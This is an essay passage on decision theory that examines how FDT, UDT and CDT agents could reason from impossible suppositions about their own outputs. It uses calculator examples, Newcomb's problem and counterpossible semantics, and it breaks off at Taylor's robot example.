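One could also choose a graph by its results. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that counterfactuals are not observable and that we can construe them in whatever way gives us a winning decision theory. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that tries to fill in the missing parts of the theory, has an example where this seems attractive. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press the button leaves it alone to avoid losing the dollar, even though three identical copies can never incur that penalty. An agent who models all three choices as one variable presses it and gets $1,000.

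We could test such graphs by programming agents with them and counting the agents' winnings. This would be an experiment on programs, much like the interventions in Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, where the agent's decision theory is a variable that somebody could change. The results would be useful to anyone designing an agent, but they would depend on the choice of games. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that somebody can always invent a game that rewards a bad theory, such as one where a predictor rewards agents for picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet.

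### When the agent knows the answer

Suppose you now do the multiplication and become certain that O_P is 669,186. If each calculator still has a 1% chance of a fault, each screen has a 99% chance of showing 669,186, and the chance that both do is 98.01% (99% × 99%). The screens are no longer correlated, so a diagram without O_P predicts them just as well, and if O_P represented your ignorance of the product, there is no longer any ignorance for it to represent.

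Yudkowsky distinguishes situations that may be impossible from those we know are impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Now that it has been proved, they can derive a contradiction from that supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky uses the distinction against Bob, who imagines himself and his exact copy reaching different decisions even though he can see that this is impossible. He concludes that an agent's model should never contain an inconsistency that the agent can see. By that standard, once you know the product, you shouldn't set O_P to 669,168.

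Fiona is nearly in this position. She can follow her own reasoning, so she is almost certain that she will take only the opaque box and 99% sure that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't lead her to switch to taking both boxes, because she still has to imagine how two-boxing would come about. Her decision function would have to return "two boxes", and in her graph the prediction depends on the same function, so the opaque box would probably be empty.

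The reply works as a calculation. An intervention replaces whatever probability a variable had before, so Fiona can set her output to "two boxes" even if she is certain that it is "one box". She couldn't condition on "two boxes", because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. But the reply depends on her graph still being right after she has learned the answer. TDT's argument was that she needs a shared variable because she is uncertain of its value, so once she knows the value, she needs some other reason to keep the variable with the same arrows.

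### Recovering the agent's ignorance

*Operationalizing FDT* deals with this problem by having the agent forget some of what she knows. The post uses the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is stranded in the desert and someone who can predict her actions will rescue her only if she is going to pay once she reaches town. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. She is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

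If she sets "my algorithm pays" to "no" and continues to believe that she is in town, she concludes that she can save 1, so she doesn't pay. If she first forgets everything that lies downstream of that variable, including her rescue, "no" leaves her in the desert with 0 and "yes" gives her 999, so she pays. The question doesn't arise in CDT, where everything downstream of an act is in the future and the agent can't have seen it yet. (In FDT's formula, the agent gets the same result by setting the variable for what her function returns when she observes that she is in town.)

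Treating the function's value as a variable also requires deciding whether to cut the arrows that lead into it. Suppose an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. She keeps the $10 if she cuts the incoming arrows, but if she leaves them in place, burning it is evidence that she will live, so she burns it. The post leaves open which version is better, so the operator is not fully defined even for an agent who has the right graph.

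The post proposes finding the graph by defining logical causality through patterns of independence, as statisticians do for ordinary causes. Suppose a second, unrelated multiplication also has two candidate answers that are 18 apart, and let S be the sum of the two products. You learn nothing about one product from the other. But if you learn that S has its middle value, you know that one product is its higher candidate and the other is its lower. Two causes of a common effect typically become dependent in this way once you learn about the effect, so we can draw arrows from both products to S.

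The method doesn't always give an answer. If we replace S with a variable for whether the products are alike, meaning both are the higher candidate or both are the lower, and all the candidates have even odds, then any two of the three variables are independent and together determine the third. This pattern is the same whichever variable we treat as the effect. According to the post, several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but real graphs probably have so many other variables that some further pattern will usually settle the direction. This may be true of the physical world, where the idea has been useful. It is harder to judge for arithmetic, where we can always define more variables and each new one raises its own questions about direction.

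Independence also doesn't help if the agent already knows all the values, since facts with probability 1 are trivially independent. One remedy in the post is to go back to an earlier state of the agent's beliefs. If she uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs, she could take the probabilities from an earlier step. But the graph could depend on which step she chooses. Her beliefs may treat 677 × 987 and 678 × 987 as independent before she learns how they are related, but afterwards each determines the other.

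The post's other remedy, which doesn't require any ignorance, counts two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of both together is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. The post would extend this to heuristic arguments, since people are often confident of a mathematical claim without a proof. A commenter objected that this measure allows only positive dependence, whereas one event can also make another less likely. The author replied that having a proof of one statement can't make another harder to prove.

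Forgetting also complicates the use of evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Suppose she can bet on tails each time she wakes. If the coin lands tails, she wins two bets, so odds of 2 to 1 are fair. If she also doubles the odds of tails on waking, because tails gives her more chances to be awake, she counts the second waking twice and bets at 4 to 1. An FDT agent risks the same double counting because she credits one decision with the acts of all her copies. The post's solution is that she should never update on observations, though she may still learn from mathematical arguments. If she multiplies 678 by 987 in her head, she may use the result, but reading it off the Mongolian screen counts as an observation. The author calls this boundary arbitrary and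 ugly, but doesn't know of a better one.

In practice, the post recommends starting with an intuitive guess at the graph, checking it against the patterns of independence, and revising it until the two agree. The author says that a proper formalisation would not need the guess. A commenter raised a related worry that the post as a whole compares decision theories largely by whether their answers seem right, even though it says a theory should give the right answer for the right reason.

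Even a finished graph of this kind might not give an agent the numbers she needs. Comparing proofs could show that 677 × 987 and 678 × 987 are closely related. But there is no proof that 678 × 987 is 669,168, so comparing proofs can't tell her what the calculator on the Moon would display if that were the product.

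## Reasoning from a false mathematical statement

An agent could take the false equation as a premise and work out what follows from it, rather than comparing proofs. Mathematicians often do this, usually to show that a premise is false. The agent instead wants to know what the calculator on Neptune would show if the product were 669,168. To find out, she has to decide which true statements to keep alongside the false one.

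### Which step gives way

A quick way to multiply 678 by 987 is to multiply it by 1,000 and then take away 678 × 13:

```
678 × 987 = 678 × (1,000 − 13)
          = 678 × 1,000 − 678 × 13
          = 678,000 − 8,814
          = 669,186
```

Suppose the product is 669,168 and every line of this working is still correct. Then 669,168 equals 669,186, and subtracting 669,168 from both sides gives 0 = 18. Dividing both sides by 18 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides of that by any number shows that the number equals 0. All numbers are then equal, so we can derive 12, or any other number, as the one Neptune's screen shows.

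Supposing a false arithmetic statement can also have false consequences outside arithmetic. Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so a person who gave no right answers would have given one. By the same reasoning, if no cosmic rays hit the calculator on Neptune, then eighteen would have hit it.

The agent therefore has to give up at least one line of the working. Suppose the calculator on Neptune uses this shortcut and has a separate circuit for each operation. What its screen shows then depends on which line she gives up:

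| Step given up | What she supposes instead | Neptune's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 678 × 13 = 8,814 | 678 × 13 = 8,832 | 669,168 |
| 678 × 1,000 = 678,000 | 678 × 1,000 = 677,982 | 669,168 |
| 678,000 − 8,814 = 669,186 | 678,000 − 8,814 = 669,168 | 669,168 |
| 678 × (1,000 − 13) = 678 × 1,000 − 678 × 13 | the two sides differ by 18 | 669,186 |

In the last row, the rule that lets us split the multiplication into two parts fails for these numbers. Every operation the machine performs gives its usual result, so the machine still shows 669,186, which is no longer the product.

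Each of these changes requires others. For example, 678 × 13 is also 6,780 + 2,034, so if it were 8,832, one of those two figures or their sum would have to change too. Some of arithmetic can stay the same. Casting out nines, an old check that compares remainders after division by 9, accepts both 8,832 and the true product, 8,814, because they differ by 18. The false equation gives no reason to choose one row of the table over another.

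Classical logic causes a further problem if the agent keeps even one proof of the true product:

```
1. The product is 669,168.                                   (supposed)
2. The product is 669,168, or Neptune's screen is blank.     (from 1)
3. The product is not 669,168.                               (proved)
4. Neptune's screen is blank.                                (from 2 and 3)
```

The same argument works with any other sentence in place of "Neptune's screen is blank", which logicians call the principle of explosion. Paraconsistent logics block the argument, usually by rejecting the step to line 4. Not every sentence then follows, but the agent still needs to know which ones do.

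### Proofs about one's own output

An agent's own output differs from 678 × 987 because she may be unable to prove what it is before she decides. A version of updateless decision theory called proof-based UDT relies on this. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each action, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, of the statement "if the agent's output is this action, the outcome is that one". It returns the action in the first such statement it proves. The "if" is a material conditional, so the statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.

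Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, takes an example from Vladimir Slepnev that writes Newcomb's problem as a program. An output of 1 means taking only the opaque box, and 2 means taking both:

```
world():
    opaque := 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return opaque + (1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The search begins with $1,001,000 and finds no proof that either action leads to this outcome. If it found one, the agent would act on it and get a different amount, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a false statement. The search then moves to $1,000,000. Substituting 1 for agent() in the program proves that an output of 1 leads to this outcome, so the agent takes one box without having to work out what taking both would yield.

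The predictor might instead run a different program, agent2(), that gives the same output as agent() but doesn't resemble it. The agent then needs a proof that the two outputs are equal, but she doesn't need a separate method for recognising copies of herself. If she and her twin in the other room provably have the same output, it is a theorem that if she outputs "cooperate", so does the twin.

The method can go wrong when the "if" part is provably false. Soares and Fallenstein consider using proof-based UDT to find the best option for a program that always outputs Low, where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program's output isn't Med, so it also proves "if the output is Med, the outcome is 3", since a material conditional with a false "if" part is true. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. The proof is valid but doesn't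 depend on what Med is worth, and people call such proofs spurious.

Spurious proofs don't mislead the procedure when it reasons about itself. If Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure never returns Med, it would also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return Med, contradicting the first proof. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. This argument assumes that the procedure can determine whether a proof exists, which no real program can always do. A comment under Nesov's post describes a safeguard called the chicken rule: if an agent proves that she won't take some action, she immediately takes it. If her reasoning is sound, she will never find such a proof.

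What the agent controls is still a puzzle, because the programs agent() and world() have no inputs and their code already settles what they return. Nesov replies that an agent can determine a constant without changing it. The agent usually can't infer whether agent() = 1 before she decides, but her deliberation is the process that settles it, and so also settles what world() returns.

Before deciding, she may be able to prove both "if my output is 1, I get $1,000,000" and "if my output is 2, I get $1,000". Nesov calls such a pair a moral argument for taking one box. Once she takes one box, the statement about taking two is true only because its "if" part is false. She couldn't have known in advance which statement this would apply to. If she could prove both that taking two boxes brings $1,000 and that it brings $2,000, she could prove that she doesn't take two, which she normally can't do.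 The case where she takes two boxes therefore looks consistent to her, although it isn't.

I think this is a good answer to the worry that deliberation is pointless when code settles the result. It also explains how an agent can reason from a false statement about her own output without absurdity. But she avoids absurdity because she can't prove what her output will be. An onlooker with more computing power might prove that she takes one box, and could then prove any claim about her payoff for taking two.

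Everyone who reasons about the calculators multiplying 678 by 987 is in the position of the onlooker reasoning about the program that always outputs Low. A few lines prove that the product isn't 669,168. Since a false statement implies anything, they also prove that if the product is 669,168, Neptune's screen is blank. A chicken rule can't be used here, because the product can't change in response to a proof about it.

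Proof-based UDT also works only when a definite outcome is provable. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to compare the expected utility of each action assuming she outputs it, including actions she won't take. Soares and Fallenstein think this requires an account of what follows from a contradictory statement. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it output something other than what it does, and what would happen to other algorithms.

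### Evidence from mathematics

David Lewis, who developed one of the standard accounts of counterfactuals, thought we could learn little by reasoning from a false mathematical statement. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, quote his reaction to an "if" part that nobody can seriously entertain: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Lewis also argued that a counterfactual seems true whenever its "if" part logically implies its "then" part, and that a contradiction logically implies everything.

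Williamson defends this view with a proof that there is no largest prime. Let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite (not prime), because it is larger than p. The proof needs both conditionals, so a theory that makes either one false conflicts with ordinary mathematical reasoning.

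Some counterpossibles do sound false. One of Williamson's examples is the claim that sick children in the South American mountains would have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle in secret. He suggests that we judge a conditional by supposing its "if" part and then asking whether we would accept the "then" part. Here we imagine Hobbes working alone and the children knowing nothing about it, so we reject the conditional. This habit usually works, but it can mislead us when the "if" part is impossible, as squaring the circle is. We are similarly tempted to reject "every golden mountain is a valley", which is true because there are no golden mountains that could be exceptions.

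These conditionals can still be useful on Lewis and Williamson's view. Somebody who trusts the speaker can learn from "if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5" that Plato could not have been Socrates. But the view makes every answer about Neptune true, so it gives the agent no way to choose between them. She could still imagine the false product and two working calculators, and conclude that both screens change. But she couldn't justify acting on that conclusion by saying that it is true and the other answers are false.

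Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, uses another part of mathematics to argue for the opposite view. The validity problem is to decide, for any sentence of a standard logical language, whether it is logically valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. There is also no algorithm for the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, or for deciding which statements of arithmetic are true. Specialists nevertheless treat these two conditionals differently:

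- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide the halting problem. (True)
- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth. (False)

They prove such results with oracle machines. An oracle machine is an idealised computer with an extra port for a device that stores the right answer to every question of a certain kind. With a device for the validity problem, a machine can answer every question about halting but not every question about arithmetic.

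Jenny argues that the "if" parts are impossible because algorithms are abstract objects, which exist either necessarily or not at all. A god might know which sentences are valid, but even a god couldn't use an algorithm that doesn't exist. If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem would count as reducible to every other, and the study of these relations would have nothing left to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should not reach conclusions that do this to an established science. Others disagree about how to interpret the science, and *The counterpossibles of science* critically discusses Jenny's argument and two similar ones.

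If Jenny is right, some counterpossibles have definite answers that nobody chose. But the device for the validity problem stores true answers, and the only impossible thing is an algorithm that produces them. A device for the agent's purposes would instead have to store a false answer, that 678 × 987 is 669,168. A calculator that looked up the product there would show 669,168 and one that did its own multiplication would show 669,186, just as if an engineer had overwritten one register and left the other alone.

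### Worlds where the arithmetic is different

Philosophers such as Daniel Nolan add impossible worlds to the standard account so that some counterpossibles can be false. Kocurek and Jerzak give a version based on work by Berto, French, Priest and Ripley. The truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way at possible worlds, but at an impossible world the model assigns true or false to each sentence independently. A sentence and its negation can therefore both be true there, and "the product is 669,168" can be true even though all the working that leads to 669,186 is true too.

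The rest works as in the standard account, except that the closest worlds where the "if" part holds may be impossible. Logical consequence depends only on the possible worlds, so classical logic remains correct for ordinary arguments. The principle of explosion no longer determines what would happen if the product were different, because the logical consequences of what is true in the closest worlds need not also be true there.

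What would happen on Neptune depends on which impossible worlds are closest. In one world where the product is 669,168, both screens show 669,168, while in another they show 669,186, as they actually do. The first world matches the actual one in having calculators that show the product, and the second matches it in what is on the screens. The basic theory doesn't specify which kind of match matters more.

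Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose a way to compare the closeness of impossible worlds. As Williamson reports it, the closer of two worlds has fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If there is a tie, the closer world preserves more of the implications that a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that counting will work when worlds contain infinitely many sentences. The agent faces a more basic difficulty because the context determines which background facts are relevant. The screens stay the same if those facts include the numbers now displayed, but change if they include the fact that both machines work properly. A logical decision theorist would choose the second set of facts, but needs a reason for choosing it.

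Williamson also objects that impossible worlds make counterfactuals too sensitive to wording. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so if a rocket on a different course would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. If counterpossibles worked the same way, we could replace "678 × 987" with "669,186", since both stand for the same number. The agent would then be supposing that 669,186 is 669,168, which has nothing to do with multiplication or the machines that do it. She needs a theory that distinguishes these suppositions. Impossible worlds provide one, but only by treating two descriptions of the same number differently.

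### Changing a single product

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) give a more detailed method in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, which examines how mathematics can help explain physical facts. Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years, and one explanation is that these numbers are prime. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, while one with a 13-year cycle meets only those with cycles of 1 and 13 years. On this explanation, they reason, the 13-year cicadas would not have had that cycle if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6.

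To evaluate the conditional, they change the mathematical fact and hold the rest of mathematics fixed. If this leads to a contradiction, they hold less fixed and try again, keeping as much as they can without a contradiction. If there are several ways to do this, they use the context to choose one. For the cicadas, they replace multiplication with multiplication*, which gives 13 for 2 and 6 but otherwise gives the same results as multiplication.

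Baron and colleagues think the argument from 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1 holds too much fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket for a photograph, and somebody asks what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. It would be silly to answer that blue would have been green because he wore a green jacket, since in the imagined case he isn't wearing the green one. They admit that it is less clear what to stop holding fixed in arithmetic, but they say this only shows that we have a decision to make, as with any counterfactual.

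The next step is to carry the change over to the physical world by holding fixed the correspondence between numbers and the cicadas' life cycles in years. A period of 13 years then divides into six periods of two years, so 13-year cicadas meet predators with two-year cycles and lose their advantage. Other correspondences must be allowed to break. If every physical quantity followed the altered numbers, the law of gravity might change and galaxies might never form, and without galaxies there would be no cicadas.

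For the calculators, we can define an operation, multiplication*, that gives 669,168 for 678 × 987 and otherwise agrees with multiplication. We also have to decide whether 987 × 678 changes. If we hold fixed that both screens show whatever multiplication* gives, both show 669,168. The calculator on the Moon, which multiplies 677 by 987, still shows 668,199. These answers are definite, and probably the ones a logical decision theorist wants.

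But they depend on our decision to hold both correspondences fixed. If we keep only the Mongolian one, Neptune's screen stays at 669,186. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that they don't justify such choices. They assume that the conditionals about cicadas are true and work out what we must hold fixed to make them true. An agent who doesn't know whether the other screen would change can't find out this way.

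The machine would also need some way to produce the new number. Multiplication* leaves addition unchanged, so a machine on Neptune that multiplies by repeated addition goes from 668,199 to 669,186 in its last step. For its screen to show 669,168, the hardware would have to malfunction. Baron and colleagues would probably not object, since they recommend removing only the contradictions that matter to the question being asked, but this contradiction does matter when the question is what the machine shows.

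Another objection is that changing the numbers gives them a new structure, so the cicada conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* makes this objection and argues that the link from the conditional's "if" part to its "then" part becomes problematic too. A simpler version of the objection applies to the calculators, since multiplication* is a different function from multiplication. Baron and colleagues reply that we can stipulate what we are talking about. A person who asks what would have happened if Malcolm Turnbull had not become Australia's prime minister is asking about Turnbull himself. Similarly, when we suppose that 17 is composite, we stipulate that the number is 17, and it would still come between 16 and 18.

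Kocurek and Jerzak think that a counterfactual with a logically impossible "if" part has a nontrivial truth value only when its words change their meaning. One of their examples is the conditional that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, would be either true or not true. This conditional is false only if the supposition changes what "or" and "not" mean. It can seem false because intuitionistic logic doesn't accept the law that every statement is either true or not true, and the usual axioms of set theory don't settle the hypothesis. But we describe imagined cases in our own language, so Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus even if people had used the two names for different objects. Likewise, if "or" and "not" keep their classical meanings, the law holds in the imagined case too.

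They suggest that the same account may cover other counterpossibles. Baron and colleagues resist this kind of reading. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can consider what would follow if it were true and if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but it is hard to believe that the impossible one is about words while the other is about the hypothesis.

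If Kocurek and Jerzak's account does apply to arithmetic, there is a coherent way to understand "if 678 × 987 were 669,168". For instance, it could describe a case where people write the last two digits of every six-digit number in reverse order and write shorter numbers as we do. They would write the product as 669,168, and they might report that number as the one on Neptune's screen. But only their way of writing numbers would differ, and the machine would light up the same segments as before. Similarly, in the twin game, changing the meaning of "cooperate" would not change what the twin does or how much money anyone gets.

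Vetter takes a position between these views in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, and argues that counterpossibles are read as being about what somebody knows when they aren't true by default. For the calculators, this means supposing you find out that the product is 669,168, which answers the question about Neptune only until you learn the real product.

### Three worries about FDT's supposition

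The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. His *On Functional Decision Theory* gives three reasons to doubt that FDT can rely on its impossible supposition.

One way to reason from a false mathematical statement is to treat it like an impossible supposition in a proof. Mathematicians accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. If FDT's conditionals work like this, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, when it actually recommends one-boxing, implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. An agent can't calculate the value of two-boxing from these contradictory conclusions.

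Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability. Under the supposition, the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could hardly reason at all. But the axioms imply that the supposition is false, so she gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they imply, which violates those laws. If she corrects this by giving probability 1 to everything the axioms imply, she is certain that the product is 669,186 and also certain that it is 669,168. The probabilities of two incompatible answers then add up to 2, and an average weighted by them is not an expected value.

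This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the FDT paper that a theorem of James Joyce's applies to FDT as well as to CDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's probabilities stay coherent under each supposition. Williamson adds that changing the laws of probability to allow probabilities conditional on a contradiction would do more harm than good, because much of probability theory's explanatory power comes from its strict laws.

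Schwarz's remaining worry is about which of FDT's other outputs stay the same when an agent supposes that one is different. Suppose FDT cooperates in the twin game and refuses to pay blackmailers. When an agent supposes that FDT defects in the twin game, should she also suppose that it pays blackmailers? If so, the cost of being blackmailed counts against defecting, even though the game involves no blackmailer. If not, she needs a reason to keep one output fixed while changing the other.

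The supposition also applies at every time and place, since it is about what FDT recommends to anyone who faces the problem. Schwarz imagines someone who is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make them miserable. Their father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. FDT therefore tells them to have children. According to Schwarz, philosophers have no good models for supposing such general statements, even when they could be true.

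Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of this reasoning, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason from the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false without knowing whether that claim is a contradiction, so the task can't be hopeless. People also notice when others are predicting them and think sensibly about how their choices bear on those predictions. An FDT agent needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output, and doesn't need to reason about impossibilities like round squares.

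The comparison with mathematicians fits only an agent who doesn't yet know her own output, and Fiona is almost certain of hers.

The restriction to a narrow class is more helpful. A simple model can have variables for the product and the two screens but none for the steps of the calculation. If the agent sets the product to 669,168, she gets ordinary probabilities for the screens, and nothing absurd follows. This answers Schwarz's first two worries for that model. But the model leaves out things she knows. If she adds 678 × 13, with its value fixed at 8,814, and keeps the rule that connects it to the product, the contradiction returns.

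The restriction doesn't settle which outputs stay fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to imagine changes in all and only the things that depend on her function's output, but they set aside the question of how she identifies them. In an earlier paper with Fallenstein, Soares was less confident that the problem is technical. They say it isn't clear that their questions about broken laws of logic are meaningful.

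Even the answer to the narrow question can depend on which law fails. Suppose a predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm but reaches the same result by a shortcut, as the calculator on Neptune does when it subtracts 8,814 from 678,000. The agent asks what the prediction would be if her algorithm had a different output. The prediction changes with her output if one of the predictor's own steps would have had a different result, but it stays the same if the rule connecting the shortcut to her algorithm would have failed instead.

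## Replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one

Supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168 leads to contradictions because the function and its inputs stay the same while the value changes. An agent can avoid the contradictions by letting the function change too. There are eight planets, and nobody can make sense of eight being nine, but the number of planets could easily have been nine. Similarly, the function that the Mongolian calculator computes could have returned 669,168 for 678, since somebody could have programmed the machine to subtract 18 after multiplying by 987. Several writers propose that an agent make suppositions of this kind about herself.

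### Being a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. When considering option A, she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this could have been true of her. Those agents might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Kocurek works out a similar idea formally. A decision situation consists of an agent's probabilities, her options and the value V she places on each option in each state of the world. Her decision algorithm, δ, gives every option in the situation a score, and she chooses the option with the highest score. CDT and FDT then differ only in what she supposes:

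```
CDT(a) := sum over states s of  P(s, if I chose a) × V(a, s)
FDT(a) := sum over states s of  P(s, if δ scored a highest) × V(a, s)
```

Imaging moves probability to the states that would hold under a supposition. If δ names the function the agent actually uses, the second line involves a counterpossible, because that function's scores are fixed. The line involves an ordinary counterfactual if δ instead means "whichever function the agent uses", just as "the number of planets" can mean however many planets there are. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits most people, who have no idea which function describes their decisions.

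On this reading, the agent should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. If her algorithm had scored one-boxing highest, the predictor would very likely have noticed and filled that box. According to Kocurek, the agent should also smoke in the lesion problem, since her algorithm doesn't explain whether she was born with a lesion.

Neither Schwarz nor Kocurek works out what an agent using these suppositions would do in the twin case, but the lesion problem strongly suggests an answer. There, the agent smokes because the supposition changes her algorithm and its effects but not its causes. Her twin's algorithm, like the lesion, isn't an effect of hers. If she had been the kind of agent who defects, her twin would have been the same and she would have won $1,000 more, so she defects. If the supposition also changed whatever made the twins think alike, her twin would change too. But in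 the lesion problem, a supposition that changed the causes of her taste for smoking would also change the lesion, and she would refrain.

Schwarz, who favours CDT, would get the twins to cooperate by changing what they care about. If the agent values her twin's winnings as much as her own, cooperating costs her $1,000 and brings the twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does.

Schwarz doesn't recommend deciding to take one box either. Schwarz thinks an agent who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit herself to one-boxing if she can, but that she will later be carrying out a plan, not making a decision. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers whether everyone should make this commitment in case they ever face the problem, and describes a second game, Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon fills the opaque one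 only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge, so committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000.

A commenter objected that people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas demons who punish it are rare. That may well be so, but the case for being a one-boxer then depends on which games are common. The supposition Schwarz suggests concerns only the problem at hand. An agent who used it would take one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in the Revenge.

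### Running a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject FDT′, a variant of their own theory. An FDT′ agent, whose actual decision function is d, works out how much she would win if she ran each of a set of other functions in place of d, and then imitates the best one.

The objection is that the predictor predicts d. If the agent imagines running another function, f, the predictor in the imagined world still studies d and predicts what d does. For the prediction to match her act, the agent must suppose that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. She then needs an account of what would follow if d behaved differently, which FDT′ was meant to avoid needing.

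Whether the objection works depends on how the predictor came to be studying d. Suppose the predictor scans whatever program is in the agent's memory on Monday and fills the boxes on Tuesday. If the agent had been running f since Sunday, the predictor would have scanned f and correctly predicted what f does. The agent can therefore work out, without supposing anything impossible, that one-boxing functions win $1,000,000. The agent then imitates one of them, and because d is the function that does the imitating, a predictor who scans d expects the agent to take one box.

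Suppose the predictor already has a copy of d in her files and never looks at the agent. Putting f into the agent wouldn't change the prediction, so FDT′ recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this predictor, and also about the twin, who runs d regardless of what the agent runs.

FDT′ has one advantage over FDT. A fully specified function has an output for every problem, so Schwarz's question about which of FDT's other outputs stay fixed doesn't arise. The agent can treat a function that defects against twins and refuses to pay blackmailers as a separate candidate from one that defects against twins and pays them.

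### Decision rules as variables

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) turns the choice of function into a variable. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with another variable that represents the mechanism behind it. In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary variables are the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the agent's winnings U. D is paired with the agent's decision rule, written D̃, and P is paired with the predictor's method. An arrow runs from D̃ to the predictor's method, because a good predictor adjusts their method to the agent's rule.

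The agent can now intervene in two places:

```
CDT:             the act d with the highest   E[U | do(D = d), what she has observed]
Updateless CDT:  the rule r with the highest  E[U | do(D̃ = r)]
```

Setting D cuts the link between rule and act, so the prediction stays the same and she takes both boxes. Setting D̃ changes the act and the prediction together, so she takes only one box.

The second formula also leaves out the agent's observations, hence the name "updateless". This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one when it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who takes only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty wins $990,010 on average, while an agent who always takes both wins $11,000. An agent who first takes into account that the large box is full sees only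 that taking both brings an extra $1,000.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin case, the agent can see that her opponent has the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working policy on each machine. They distinguish two ways to understand an intervention on the agent's policy. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code on her machine, which has no effect on her opponent. A logical intervention changes how that code compiles in every case, so it changes both policies. The two notions give the same graph in Newcomb's problem, so physical dependence is enough for one-boxing. In the twin case, updateless CDT defects, and only the logical version, which they identify with FDT, cooperates.

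The two notions also differ in how anyone could learn an intervention's effects. For updateless CDT, a researcher could randomly assign a decision rule to each of many similar agents and record their winnings. MacDermott and colleagues know of no such procedure for the logical version, even in principle.

A logical intervention can have a physical counterpart. If both machines use the same compiler, an engineer can change both policies by altering that compiler. But the compiler is then an ordinary common cause, and this approach doesn't work if each machine has its own compiler.

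### When the agent has read her own code

Kocurek makes an exception for agents who know which function they run. An artificial agent might have read its source code, and a decision theorist might be sure of using a favourite theory whatever it recommended. If such agents hold this knowledge fixed while supposing a different output, "whichever function I use" again refers to one specific function, so the supposition is again a counterpossible.

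Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* is about an agent in this position. A robot learns that its source code is A. It takes action X, although it felt it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y, but no such world exists.

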